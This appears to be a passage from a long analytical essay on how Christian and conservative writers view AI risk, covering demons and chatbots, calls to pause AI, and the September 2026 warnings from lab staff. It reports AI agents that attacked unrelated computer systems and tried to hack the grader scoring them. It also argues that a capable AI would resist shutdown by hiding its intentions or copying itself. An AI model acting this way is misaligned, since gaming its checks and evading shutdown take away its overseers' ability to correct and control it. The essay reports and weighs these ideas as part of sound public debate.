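Moore comes closest to describing catastrophe when he warns of an arms race worse than the nuclear one, because nuclear weapons "cannot design other nuclear weapons". Yet he rejects the most extreme remedy. He writes that outlawing AI in Congress would be like "banning the bomb" and would leave America and its allies at the mercy of China and Russia. This is a better treatment of China than Noonan's comparison with organ harvesting, but it applies only to a ban that binds one side. Someone also has to launch a bomb, whereas an AI system that could design its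 successors might act on its own, a difference Moore had just pointed out. He proposes no policy of his own, but he wants Christians to remember that God calls them by name and that the image of God cannot be reduced to intelligence or language.

Safer AI would not remove Moore's worry, as Tyler Austin Harper, who describes himself as a not especially observant Presbyterian, explains in The Atlantic's *There Is Already a Word for the Deep Moral Failures of AI* (2026). Even if AI no longer damaged the environment, workers had better protection, and nobody used it for war or surveillance, people could still hand over the most interesting parts of their lives to it. An AI system that did exactly what its makers intended might be worse in this respect, because it would be a more tempting substitute for a friend.

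### Littlejohn and the first weeks of Covid

Brad Littlejohn, a Protestant political theologian, fears for society as a whole. In his 2025 essay "When the Music Stops", he recalls sitting beside his dying grandfather in January 2020 and reading that China was about to lock down Wuhan. Official figures put deaths at 3 to 6 percent of known cases, but sober analysts already thought that the virus killed fewer than 1 percent of the people it infected. Littlejohn expected the virus to do its worst damage to "the body politic". Americans were lonely and polarized, trusted few authorities and avoided even thinking about death, so he thought a disease less deadly than the Black Death could cause hysteria and political breakdown.

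Littlejohn felt the same dread after two dinner discussions about AI in one week. At each, the speaker assigned to be the optimist thought people could keep a smarter-than-human AI under control. But both seemed to accept that AI would soon put a remarkable number of people out of work, especially recent graduates, further damage children's attention, and leave a small elite far ahead of everyone else in income and power. Littlejohn is right to take these concessions seriously, since the speakers were there to defend AI, but two speakers are weak evidence for a forecast. His case is stronger when he describes what was already happening. Teachers suspected students of using AI to write their essays, students suspected teachers of using it to grade them, and employers could not tell what a good interview proved.

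He fears a breakdown of work, education and trust, perhaps as bad as the crises of the fifth or fourteenth centuries, but he is sure that humanity would survive it. The plague killed at least a third of Europe in the fourteenth century, and most people would call deaths on that scale a catastrophe. On extinction, he compares Kokotajlo's scenario to the worst predictions about Covid and says "maybe, but probably not".

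The Covid comparison is least helpful on this last point. In early 2020 doctors could count cases and deaths and compare them with earlier epidemics. There are no comparable data for superintelligence, so nobody can set aside the worst case in the same way. Littlejohn also doubts that homeowners would let a robot plumber into the house. Their reluctance, like Douthat's loyalty to his human assistant, would not stop an army from using AI.

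He also dismisses the benefits too quickly. He grants that AI may cure rare childhood cancers, then asks what that is worth if teen suicides soar. But the AI that helps find a cancer drug need not be the one a lonely teenager talks to, and a legislature can restrict either without restricting the other.

Littlejohn thinks that AI acceleration is coming "one way or another", and he wants institutions to prepare for it. They failed to prepare in January and February 2020, when scientists could have studied ways to limit the damage and churches and schools could have made plans. The need to prepare is also a reason to slow down, which he doesn't mention. If schools and churches have already wasted three years, as he says, a slowdown would give them more time to prepare.

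### Demons and chatbots

Rod Dreher, an American conservative who converted to Orthodoxy in 2006, makes the strongest claim about deformation. He told Daniel Oppenheimer, in *American Demons* (2024), that he could think of no greater danger than people surrendering their humanity to technology, above all to AI. He then turned to the Holocaust, in which a technologically advanced nation used its science for mass murder. He fears that people who forget that they bear the image of God, and that they are fallen, will do something similar again. In this argument, deformation leads humans to kill, and an AI system that obeyed them perfectly would only make the killing easier.

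Dreher also takes seriously the idea that demons speak through chatbots. According to RealClearReligion's *Is AI Demonic?* (2025), in 2023 he investigated a video in which a father described his son's conversation with one. The boy asked whether it was a disembodied spirit, and it eventually told him that it was a demon and a child of Satan, but a nice one. Patheos' *Are Demons Using AI?* describes what appears to be the same conversation, adding that the chatbot's makers had designed it to imitate celebrities and that it put smiley faces in its answers. A program built to play characters could play a spirit when a thirteen-year-old asked it about spirits, so no demon is needed to explain the conversation.

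Dreher was more careful in a 2025 post, "AI As Ouija Board & Familiar". Patheos' *Are There Spirits In AI?* quotes his conclusion that if spiritual entities really do sometimes manifest through AI, then "we are going at full speed into a very different world". He had told Oppenheimer that wrongly accepting a false spiritual experience is riskier than wrongly rejecting a true one. By that rule, he should set the boy's demon aside until he has better evidence. The Patheos writer, a pagan, thinks spirits may well use chatbots but asks why Dreher assumes that they must belong to either God or the Devil. A Christian can answer that from doctrine, but not from chatbot output.

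Kingsnorth goes further than Dreher. In *Rage Against the Machine*, an essay for The Free Press that Touchstone magazine also published as *AI Demonic* (2023), he asks whether AI comes from the realm that earlier cultures called demonic. He practiced Wicca before his baptism in the Orthodox Church, according to The Russell Moore Show's *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI* (2025).

Kingsnorth begins with the Bing transcript that had alarmed Noonan, which gives him the impression of "some being struggling to be born". He repeats a claim from a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, that AI systems trained to use English had secretly taught themselves Persian. He then quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who wrote that many developers feel a responsibility "to usher this new form of intelligence into the world". Kingsnorth asks whom they are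 ushering in. He finds a possible answer in the occultist Rudolf Steiner, who taught in 1919 that Ahriman, a cold and calculating spirit of pure matter, would one day take physical form. In 1986 a computer scientist named David Black suggested that computers would be Ahriman's body. Kingsnorth does not accept Steiner's theology. But he first asks whether something is arriving and later finds it "obvious" that it is, with the internet as its nervous system.

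The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A model can learn Persian because its training text includes Persian. "Usher" was Klein's word, but Kingsnorth treats it as a confession by the developers. The notes for Moore's podcast interview with Kingsnorth contain a related mistake. They say that his theory of AI as "invocation" sounds insane, but that the people who create these systems do not fully understand them either. That is true, but a gap in human knowledge doesn't favor his explanation over any other.

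Kingsnorth has a simpler argument, which Mere Orthodoxy's *AI and the Forces of Darkness* quotes. Anyone who believes that demons try to draw people away from God should expect them to use technology, because it is the best way to get our attention. A Christian might well accept this, and Mere Orthodoxy's *Augustine, AI, and the Demon Heuristic* points out that Augustine did not deny that demons exist. But the argument applies equally to television, so it gives no reason to think AI is any more dangerous than television. It is also unclear how much Kingsnorth's argument depends on demons. In his 2025 book "Against the Machine", the Machine is sometimes a spiritual presence and sometimes "a tendency within us", as The New Atlantis' *The Cassandra of ‘The Machine’* observes. If it is a tendency within us, people could be deforming themselves even if spirits did not exist.

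Predictions of this kind are also hard to check. The Spectator's *Will we ever stop predicting the end of civilisation?* asks how long anyone must wait before Kingsnorth's conclusions can count as valid. In *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, by contrast, Leighton Woodhouse admires *AI 2027* because its dates are specific enough that they could be proven embarrassingly wrong.

Kingsnorth also argues briefly, and separately from his claims about Ahriman, that AI may kill us. He cites a poll in which more than half of the AI developers who responded saw at least a ten percent chance of human extinction. These are guesses, but they come from people who know the technology. They don't depend on Steiner's ideas, so even a reader who finds Ahriman ridiculous has to consider them.

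### Pause, law or abstinence

If AI may kill everyone, neither declining to use it nor taking Walther's long walks will protect people. They need a limit that binds the companies building it, and a pause would give researchers time to look for a way to make it safe. Yet none of the four writers argues for a pause in these pieces. Kingsnorth says the moratorium proposed in 2023 "never will" come, but his only argument is that it had not come yet.

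A pause in AI development is a poor remedy for spiritual deformation because it would stop companies from training the next model but leave the present ones on people's phones, still writing students' essays and posing as girlfriends. Age limits for companion chatbots and handwritten exams would do more. *The real threat of AI is spiritual*, a 2025 Spectator editorial, warns of "a kind of spiritual death" as people hand more over to machines, and is consistent in also rejecting any attempt to stop AI.

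Both Orthodox writers prefer abstinence as a remedy. Dreher's 2024 book "Living in Wonder" advises readers to put away their screens and repeat the Jesus Prayer, preferably hundreds of times, according to Christianity Today's *Make Christianity Spooky Again* (2024). Kingsnorth recommends "technological ascesis", after the Christian practice of self-denial. He has no smartphone, refuses to scan QR codes and turns his computer off on weekends. He admits that this may not be enough, and suggests that some people should take a hammer to their phones and form communities offline. Abstinence could protect a family from the effects of using screens, but it would do much less about the harms Littlejohn describes. Those require laws, because a family without screens still has neighbors who have lost their jobs or no longer trust anyone.

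If demons speak through chatbots, Christians should stop talking to them, and churches could forbid it as they forbid séances. Pausing AI development would make little sense, since no safety research could make a demon trustworthy. A legislature that represents people of every belief and none could not act on this ground, but it may not need to. Addison Hodges Hart, who writes on Orthodoxy, does not dismiss the idea that spirits are involved when chatbot "friends" turn malevolent. But the harms he lists, including worsened psychosis and suicide, would justify regulation even if software were the only cause.

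### Whether fear of AI is a kind of worship

Some believers object that alarm about AI attributes to machines a power that belongs to God. First Things' *Demons and ChatGPT* develops this objection most fully, responding to reports of users who believed that ChatGPT had put them in touch with other realms. The essay argues that ChatGPT has "no mind, no soul, no intention". Augustine wrote that the animal entrails studied by diviners meant nothing in themselves, and that demons took advantage of the diviners' belief that they did. On this view, the same is true of chatbots, and the "only real threat" is that people will go along with the delusion that a thing they made is their friend or their superior. The essay does not discuss superintelligence, but the objection extends easily to people who expect AI to end the world, because they have already accepted that it is our superior.

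Others criticize the apocalyptic talk itself. In *demonic possession and artificial intelligence*, culturedopinion asks whether visions of evil superintelligence are themselves in some way demonic. C.R. Wiley, a pastor, calls the future that Silicon Valley promises a "secular eschaton" in WORLD's *AI Jesus and other heresies from Silicon Valley*. In this rival Last Judgment, the clever gain something like eternal life and the rest live on welfare.

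The objection applies strongly to Kingsnorth. He calls the Machine "our new god" and wants people to refuse to worship it, but he also describes it as a vast living body that nobody can stop, roughly as its worshipers would.

It does not work against the plain claim that AI may kill us, because a Christian can believe that a hydrogen bomb would destroy a city without thinking the bomb divine. First Things grants that AI will stay subservient to human judgment "unless we abdicate", and people might abdicate gradually, by putting AI systems in charge of a power grid and then of an army. The systems' lack of a mind would not protect anyone after that. Moore notes that in Genesis God does not scoff at what the builders of Babel can do, but says that nothing they propose will now be impossible for them.

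Some believers also trust that God will not let humanity die out before Christ returns. That belief does not rule out the deaths of billions, and Dreher's example of the Holocaust shows how much evil God has permitted. Wiley compares Silicon Valley's promises to those of communism, which never came true. But communist governments still killed tens of millions of people, and even if engineers are wrong to think they are building a god, they could still build something they cannot switch off.

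## September 2026: conservative columnists respond to warnings from inside the labs

In September 2026, people who build AI warned that it may kill us. Conservatives who could dismiss a novelist's talk of Ahriman found it harder to dismiss Anthropic's staff, and they spent the rest of the month arguing about whether to believe them.

### From Coxon's resignation to Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On Tuesday 8 September he announced on X that he was quitting Anthropic and leaving the industry because both companies were "gambling with our lives", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He thought their safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, though he did not accuse either company of faking it. Researchers who see the hazards carry on, he said,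 because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not make such a decision alone. Noonan had reached the same conclusion in 2023, but she based it on the makers' bad character, while Coxon based it only on the competition between them.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

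The number is one man's judgment. Anyone can check a forecaster's 10 percent chance of rain against thousands of earlier forecasts, but there is no such record for superintelligence. Hubinger's remark about the plan is better evidence, because he is in a position to know whether his company has one and had good reason to keep quiet if it did not.

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he asked the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked other people's computer systems, though nobody had asked them to and the systems had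 nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their performance. Like the agent that ran past the coin, they pursued something other than what their makers wanted.

The swarm hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

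Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that none of this meant halting model training, so he was asking for much less than Noonan had in 2023.

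He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then so weak that studying their misbehavior would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers could learn a lot from them in an extra year or two. This argument explains how to use the time, which Noonan's early columns did not. But it is a little unfair to people who wanted a pause in 2023, since governments could have spent that year training inspectors and negotiating with China, neither of which required a model capable of deceit.

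*Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". On Monday 14 September, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, then called AI risk a "HOAX". Conservative columnists now faced a disagreement between the heads of three AI companies and the leader of the Republican Party.

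### The case for a political response

Charlie Sykes, a former conservative radio host and a critic of Trump, was one of the first to react. In *Begun the AI Wars Have*, Sykes (2026) asked whether warnings of human extinction did not "deserve some attention". Before discussing them, he covered Trump's promise of $5,000 checks, the price of oil and a senator who might switch parties. Douthat had complained in January that this kind of news crowds out AI.

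Luke Nicastro, who had described the right's three camps in August, went further on 16 September, arguing in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026) that the need for a political response was growing more urgent. He was struck by who was giving the warnings. Coxon had left a lucrative job, a colleague who stayed had backed him up, and then Amodei, the head of the company, had asked for government regulation as well as voluntary cooperation. Nicastro made fun of the title of Amodei's essay, which sounded to him like an instruction to walk back and forth along a border, but he took the essay seriously.

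He also saw a chance that the country would act before things got really bad. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies supported slowing down. On 15 September Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator, headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. But the White House opposed a slowdown, with support from the Pentagon, congressional Republicans and executives of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. They mainly argued that America had to beat China, and had also begun to blame doubts about AI on effective altruists.

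Sharing a stage doesn't make Bannon and Sanders right, and they might not agree on a bill. Nicastro has a stronger case for treating the problem as political. Anthropic can invite evaluators in by itself, but Amodei's second step needs government support and his third requires diplomacy. With Republicans in power, a slowdown would require the president to change his mind or Republicans in Congress to defy him.

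Compact had already published a more radical argument. *On AI, Bernie Is the Last Conservative* notes that Sanders, almost alone among politicians, had proposed a pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence, and counts this as a conservative instinct because AI is "the ultimate devil you don't know". A reader can accept this without trusting Hubinger's number, since this kind of conservative expects the innovator to show that a change is safe. Applied to every invention, the rule would have kept out many good ones, but it makes more sense for superintelligence, which, unlike most bad inventions, might be impossible to withdraw.

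Some conservatives may have hesitated simply because Sanders was on the other side. Barton Swaim had criticized Pope Leo for sounding like the left. In *The Left Is Right About AI*, published on 26 September, Day (2026) asked readers of The American Conservative not to let polarization get in the way of careful thinking.

### Lowry looks for a mechanism

Rich Lowry, the longtime editor of National Review, found an AI apocalypse implausible. In *Will AI destroy humanity?*, a column of 14 September, Lowry (2026) argued that a hostile superintelligence would have to act in the physical world, for example by launching nuclear weapons, manufacturing killer robots or releasing a virus. He thought that people who had seen the "Terminator" films, in which a system called Skynet controls the nuclear arsenal and turns it on humanity, would not be foolish enough to repeat that mistake. An AI system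 without physical agency, he wrote, could "presumably be unplugged or contained". He thought a criminal who used AI to design a virus would be dangerous, but considered that a different problem, and he argued that attacks on banks or infrastructure would not endanger all of mankind.

It is fair to ask how AI would cause extinction, and people who predict it often don't explain. Lowry's own list includes two routes to catastrophe that don't require anyone to hand over the nuclear arsenal. A system that controlled a large botnet could steal money and pay or trick people into doing physical work for it, much as fraudsters already do by email. In Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario, governments willingly give AI systems factories and weapons because they fear China. Two days after Lowry's column, Nicastro reported that the Pentagon was calling itself an "AI-FIRST WAR DEPARTMENT". This is far less extreme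 than giving AI the launch codes, but it doesn't suggest that the films have made officials cautious.

Lowry also set a very high threshold by asking whether AI could kill everyone. An attack that killed a tenth of humanity would not meet it, and neither would a permanent loss of human control that left most people alive.

His confidence in unplugging conflicts with a detail he mentions in parentheses, that Skynet decided humans were a threat after they tried to deactivate it. A capable system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not reach the goal afterward. It might hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere. A botnet has no single plug, since it runs on computers belonging to thousands or millions of people.

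Lowry was right to separate misuse from an AI system that acts against people on its own. But he put off safeguards against misuse to "a world years from now", although AI companies had already added protections against biological weapons in 2025.

### Chatbot mistakes and hacking agents

Lowry wrote that ChatGPT can get basic math or the New York Yankees roster wrong, so "surely it can't carry out the complex tasks" that an apocalypse would involve. He added that the labs had much more powerful models. The attacks by OpenAI's agents, which Amodei had described two days earlier, show that a chatbot's mistakes are poor evidence of what such models can do.

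Amodei writes that the models of 2023 were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Three years later, he says, OpenAI's agents attacked together like a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He admits that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company, Anthropic. METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, published an investigation of the OpenAI incident in August, and Amodei names it as the kind of evaluator that companies should give access to.

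The incident contradicts Lowry's inference. AI abilities are much more uneven than ours, so a model can be wrong about a shortstop and still be a capable hacker. People naturally judge a machine by its silliest mistakes because a person who couldn't add would be unlikely to break into a computer network.

His conclusion might still be right. Bengio and colleagues described three conditions for loss of control. The incident most strongly supports one of them, a tendency to act against human wishes, since nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets. It is much weaker evidence that the agents could defeat people determined to stop them, and breaking into computers is much easier than killing everybody.

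Lowry may well have been right about the models that existed in September. Coxon and Hubinger said nothing to contradict him, because they were talking about systems that companies might build over the following years. But Amodei feared a swarm that was more capable than OpenAI's, even if it behaved no worse, and AI companies were working hard to make their models more capable. That is a good argument for letting the safety work catch up first, as Amodei wanted.

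### Failed prophets and interested witnesses

Other skeptics paid less attention to the machines than to the people giving the warnings. In The Patriot Post's *Will AI Cause Doomsday?* (2026), the syndicated columnist Cal Thomas listed doomsdays that never came. People feared the poisonous gases of Halley's Comet in 1910 and the end of the Maya calendar in 2012. The radio preacher Harold Camping announced up to a dozen dates for the end. In 1806, crowds went to see a hen in Leeds that laid eggs marked "Christ is coming," until someone discovered that her owner had written on the eggs and put them back inside the hen. Thomas concluded that AI calls for caution but probably not panic.

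A list of past doomsday predictions can contain only failures, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. The list also mixes baseless warnings with ones that had some basis. Hubinger studies the AI systems he is worried about, while the hen's owner had no comparable basis for a warning. Thomas thinks nuclear weapons are the greater threat, and Camping's failed prediction does not lead him to dismiss that danger.

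A few days later, Thomas (2026) raised a different worry in *Can we risk outsourcing thought?*, suggesting that people are losing their natural intelligence and may let AI do their thinking for them. This is closer to Levin's complaint about shortcuts than to Coxon's warning, and it could come true even if AI were perfectly obedient.

Ann Coulter more bluntly attributed the warnings to a desire for monopoly, in a column headed "Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!" The Patriot Post's *The Secret's Out* (2026) similarly warns that AI companies are demanding regulation to block new entrants. Amodei gave this suspicion some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing would let the leading companies do their safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", since a rule that protects every company's position benefits whichever is ahead. Legislators should therefore be wary of letting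 Anthropic draft the rules. But Coxon had left the industry and had no market share to protect, and the attacks by OpenAI's agents embarrassed the company rather than promoting it.

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute argued in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026) that calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence were bound to come because people across the political spectrum dislike the risk and disruption of technology-driven capitalism. That temperament may well describe some supporters of a ban, but it fits Altman and Musk poorly, since they have done as much as anyone to cause such disruption and still wanted a slowdown.

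### Lind and the laws already on the books

Michael Lind, a political writer, argued on 24 September that governments already have most of the laws they need. The headline of Lind (2026), *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, suggests a false alarm, but Covid was real and killed millions of people. People still dispute whether governments chose good measures in a hurry, so the comparison better supports the column's subheading, "Rushed regulation is bad regulation". Brad Littlejohn had instead concluded from the epidemic that institutions should have prepared while there was time.

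Lind was impressed that Trump and Lina Khan, who enforced competition law under President Biden, had taken similar positions. On 19 September Trump promised to cherish the industry while using the existing criminal and civil justice system to go "looking for BAD". Khan wrote that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books", and that officials can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous products. But the two agree less than Lind suggests, because Khan also wanted "any new efforts alongside" the enforcement of existing law. She was warning against delay more than against new rules.

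Lind mainly argues that AI is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security, and that "There is no 'one' AI." For many purposes he is right. A hospital regulator knows more about diagnosis than an AI agency would, and a banking regulator knows more about loans. But hospitals and banks may be using the same underlying model, and neither regulator is responsible for checking whether that model has learned a goal its makers did not intend. The attacks Amodei had in mind came from agents whose performance was still being graded, and they did not belong to any one sector.

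Lind also rejects self-regulation by the industry. The law professor Aram Gavoor defends it mostly with examples from industries that could do the public only minor harm, and Lind thinks these are a poor guide to AI. This is a good reason not to be satisfied with Amodei's voluntary first step. It is also a problem for Lind, because a law that punishes a company afterward is less useful when the possible harm is greater. Prosecutors can deter a careless executive who expects to live to stand trial, but they can do little to deter one who sincerely believes that his product is safe.

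### Cass and the lessons of climate change

Oren Cass, a policy writer on the populist right, tried to find a position between Trump and Hubinger in *How to Worry About AI*, an essay for Commonplace magazine. Welborn (2026) posted its opening on the conservative site Hot Air on 27 September. The AI debate reminded Cass of 2015, when Barack Obama called climate change the greatest threat to future generations, Pope Francis wrote an encyclical about it, and everyone wanted global coordination but did not trust China. In 2026, Cass saw another papal encyclical and the same problem with China, but this time the president called the danger a hoax.

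Cass says neither risk is a hoax. In his earlier work on climate, he accepted the physical science of rising temperatures but rejected the "poorly constructed causal chains" linking them to catastrophe. He thinks the fight between catastrophism and complacency leaves too little room for the pragmatism with which people usually "muddle through".

His demand for a sound causal chain improves on Lowry's because it lets a reader accept part of a warning. Someone might agree that AI agents can break into networks and that companies cannot fully control them, yet still doubt that this leads to extinction. The climate comparison holds up less well on muddling through, which takes several attempts. The climate changes over decades, and people can measure it, build sea walls and correct a bad policy. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence were also the last, there would be no second attempt.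 There may also be less time to notice mistakes if AI is now speeding up its own development.

Cass sees part of this difficulty. He worries that his habits of mind lead him to reject any prediction of cataclysm, which "would serve me poorly if cataclysm were indeed imminent". Few of the other columnists on either side examined their own habits as frankly.

### China and the terms of a slowdown

Lowry doubts the Skynet scenario, but his best argument holds even if the alarmists are right. He wrote that a deal with China to slow down could not be trusted, and that China might use it to overtake the United States in secret. We would still get Skynet, "only with Chinese characteristics". The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, from that summer, supports this with the record of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. There were five recognized nuclear powers when the treaty was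 ratified, and four more countries have since acquired the bomb. The Free Beacon credits American protection of allies, more than the treaty, with keeping the number down. It adds that Chinese hackers have already used a freely downloadable AI model against Taiwanese government websites, so no sensible leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools.

Four new nuclear powers in more than half a century is fewer than many people expected in the 1960s, whoever deserves the credit. But the comparison shows that a treaty on AI would need more than signatures. A country can also slow the development of new models while keeping the ones it already uses to defend its networks, which answers part of Lowry's concern that America will need AI to protect itself from AI.

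Amodei put China last for this reason, and his first two steps could begin without it. He thought that companies in democratic countries could slow down together and still keep the American lead. That depends on the size of the lead and the length of the slowdown, and a year or two might be enough to erase it. If so, Lowry's objection would fully apply again. But on the view Lowry granted for the sake of argument, an American Skynet would be no better than a Chinese one, so racing ahead is not safe either.

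By November Amodei wanted legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, lists Amodei's five principles in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general. The speed limit is close to the pause on self-improving AI in Noonan's column that month. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also objected to treating the danger as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on what builders and governments do. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

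Noonan's October column followed another warning from inside the industry, from a Google executive who expected serious incidents to start in 2027. In a column just before the midterm elections, she listed AI and "the calamities it makes possible" among voters' worries, after prices and corruption. She hoped the Republicans would lose badly enough to rebuild their party, but did not give AI as the reason.

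## How these writers differ from the tech right

When Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September 2026, the investor Marc Andreessen had been arguing for three years that delay kills people. Andreessen co-founded a firm that invests in AI companies, so he, like Amodei, has a financial stake in whether the industry slows down. Peter Thiel, another investor, worries less about AI than about the kind of government that could stop it. Many of the writers who fear catastrophe share a party or a religion with these men but disagree with them about what technology is for and who should control it.

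### The case for speed

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argued that human intelligence is the reason we have science, medicine and energy and no longer live in mud huts. He said AI would add to that intelligence by giving every child an endlessly patient tutor and every scientist a collaborator. That October, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) listed causes of death that AI might prevent, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concluded that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

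Delaying AI is not murder, just as a regulator who holds back a drug for testing does not murder the patients who may die waiting. But the deaths would be real, and the columnists who want a pause have not tried to estimate them. About 60 million people die each year. If a one-year pause delayed by a year technology that would have saved a tenth of them, six million people would die as a result. The pause would still save more people than it killed if it lowered the chance of AI killing all eight billion of us by more than about one in 1,300. This calculation counts only people who are alive now, and nobody knows the real figures. If a pause did nothing for safety, it would only kill people, as Andreessen says. His argument from lost lives therefore depends on how good his reasons are for thinking the danger is tiny.

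In his essay, Andreessen mainly argues that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", because it is not alive. He calls the fear that it will kill us a category error, and thinks it will no more come to life than a toaster will. Brooks once found a similar thought comforting, but OpenAI's agents attacked other people's computers without being alive. Alan Jacobs, a Christian literary scholar who published the essay with his own notes in the margins, noticed that Andreessen describes AI as "infinitely compassionate" when it tutors children but as mere code when someone worries about it. Jacobs himself sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thinks Andreessen never gave a reason for dismissing the fear.

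In 2023, Andreessen also asked, reasonably, how the prediction of catastrophe could be tested and how anyone would know that danger was near. Researchers can now partly answer these questions by checking whether a model deceives its overseers or disables the controls on it. They cannot run a test of extinction itself, just as they cannot run one of nuclear war.

He accepts that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will use AI to do harm. He answers that their crimes are already illegal, as Lind would also argue, and that defenders should use AI to stop them. He adds that a ban on AI could work only under a world government that monitored every computer. This claim is too strong for the near term, because training the most powerful models takes enormous data centers, which inspectors could find and visit without searching anyone's laptop. It is a better objection to a permanent ban,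 because if training keeps getting cheaper, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller machines.

### Thiel and Douthat, June 2025

Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, is much less cheerful than Andreessen. A month after his conversation with Kokotajlo, Douthat interviewed Thiel for the New York Times podcast "Interesting Times", in an episode titled *A Mind-Bending Conversation with Peter Thiel*. They began with Thiel's view that progress outside computing has stagnated for about half a century. He wants people to take more scientific risks, including in the search for longer life. He guessed that AI would be roughly as important as the internet. In Douthat's later comparison of AI to the discovery of the Americas, that forecast corresponds to finding a few more islands. Thiel wanted to press on with AI anyway because he saw little else that might end the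 stagnation.

About halfway through their conversation, Douthat and Thiel turned to how the human race might change. Douthat asked whether Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, and Douthat remarked on how long he was taking. Thiel then said yes, but that he would also like humanity to solve its problems radically. Know Your Meme's *What's With All The Memes About Peter Thiel Being The 'Antichrist'?* (2025) described him as seeming to try to choose his words carefully. The clip became a joke across the internet.

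The pause is poor evidence that Thiel would welcome extinction. He went on to describe a transhumanism in which people could change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, and complained that existing efforts were too modest. Someone who hopes for that might have paused because he wondered whether the result would still be the human race. Thiel was talking about altering people, whereas the technologists Douthat had described to Kokotajlo would let machines replace us. Still, most people would find the question easy, and Thiel has far more influence over AI than they do.

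Thiel also claimed Christian support. He said the Orthodox criticism of transhumanism is that it does not go far enough, because it would change the body and leave out the soul. Douthat answered that Christians expect a perfected body and soul by God's grace, and that a person who tries to get there alone with machines is likely to end up as a character in a dystopia. Douthat objects to the belief that technology can supply what Christians hope for from God. Thiel can fairly reply that Christians already use medicine to put off death, but they can do that without holding this belief.

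In the last part of the interview, Thiel explained how he thinks the Antichrist, the deceiver whom Christians expect before the end of the world, could win power. Older accounts had him do it through hypnotic speeches, but Thiel's version has a more believable method: "You talk about existential risk nonstop". Frightened people would then accept control over science in return for safety. Thiel said that the usual political solution to such risks is "one-world governance". Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* treats this remark as the key to Thiel's interest in the subject.

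Douthat wondered, half joking, whether the Antichrist might use the tools that Thiel is building. Palantir sells software for surveillance and war, which a world ruler would find useful. Thiel answered that there were various scenarios and that he obviously did not think he was doing this. Know Your Meme's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist Ross Douthat Interview* says the exchange went viral because of his slow, stammering reply. The question deserved a fuller answer, because a tyrant needs some way to watch and coerce people, and software might provide it while a fear of AI does not.

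### The Antichrist as a regulator

Thiel developed the argument in four private lectures in San Francisco that September, in another series near the Vatican in March 2026, and in two essays for First Things that he wrote with Sam Wolfe. According to *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Thiel says the Antichrist might have looked like a mad scientist in earlier centuries, but today would be a kindly administrator who promises "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Thiel calls the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky the Antichrist's "legionnaires". He thinks they are helping to build institutions that a tyrant could later take over, though he does not think they mean any harm.

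Much of this argument doesn't depend on the theology. Preventing a worldwide danger may require worldwide power. A government able to stop research everywhere would have no rivals, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee, so if it became a tyranny it might last for a very long time. *EA as Antichrist*, an Effective Altruism Forum post summarizing Thiel's views, reports that he expects such a state to be stagnant and thinks AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. In his view, slowing AI down would therefore bring that state closer, both by creating the means of control and by removing the best alternative to stagnation.

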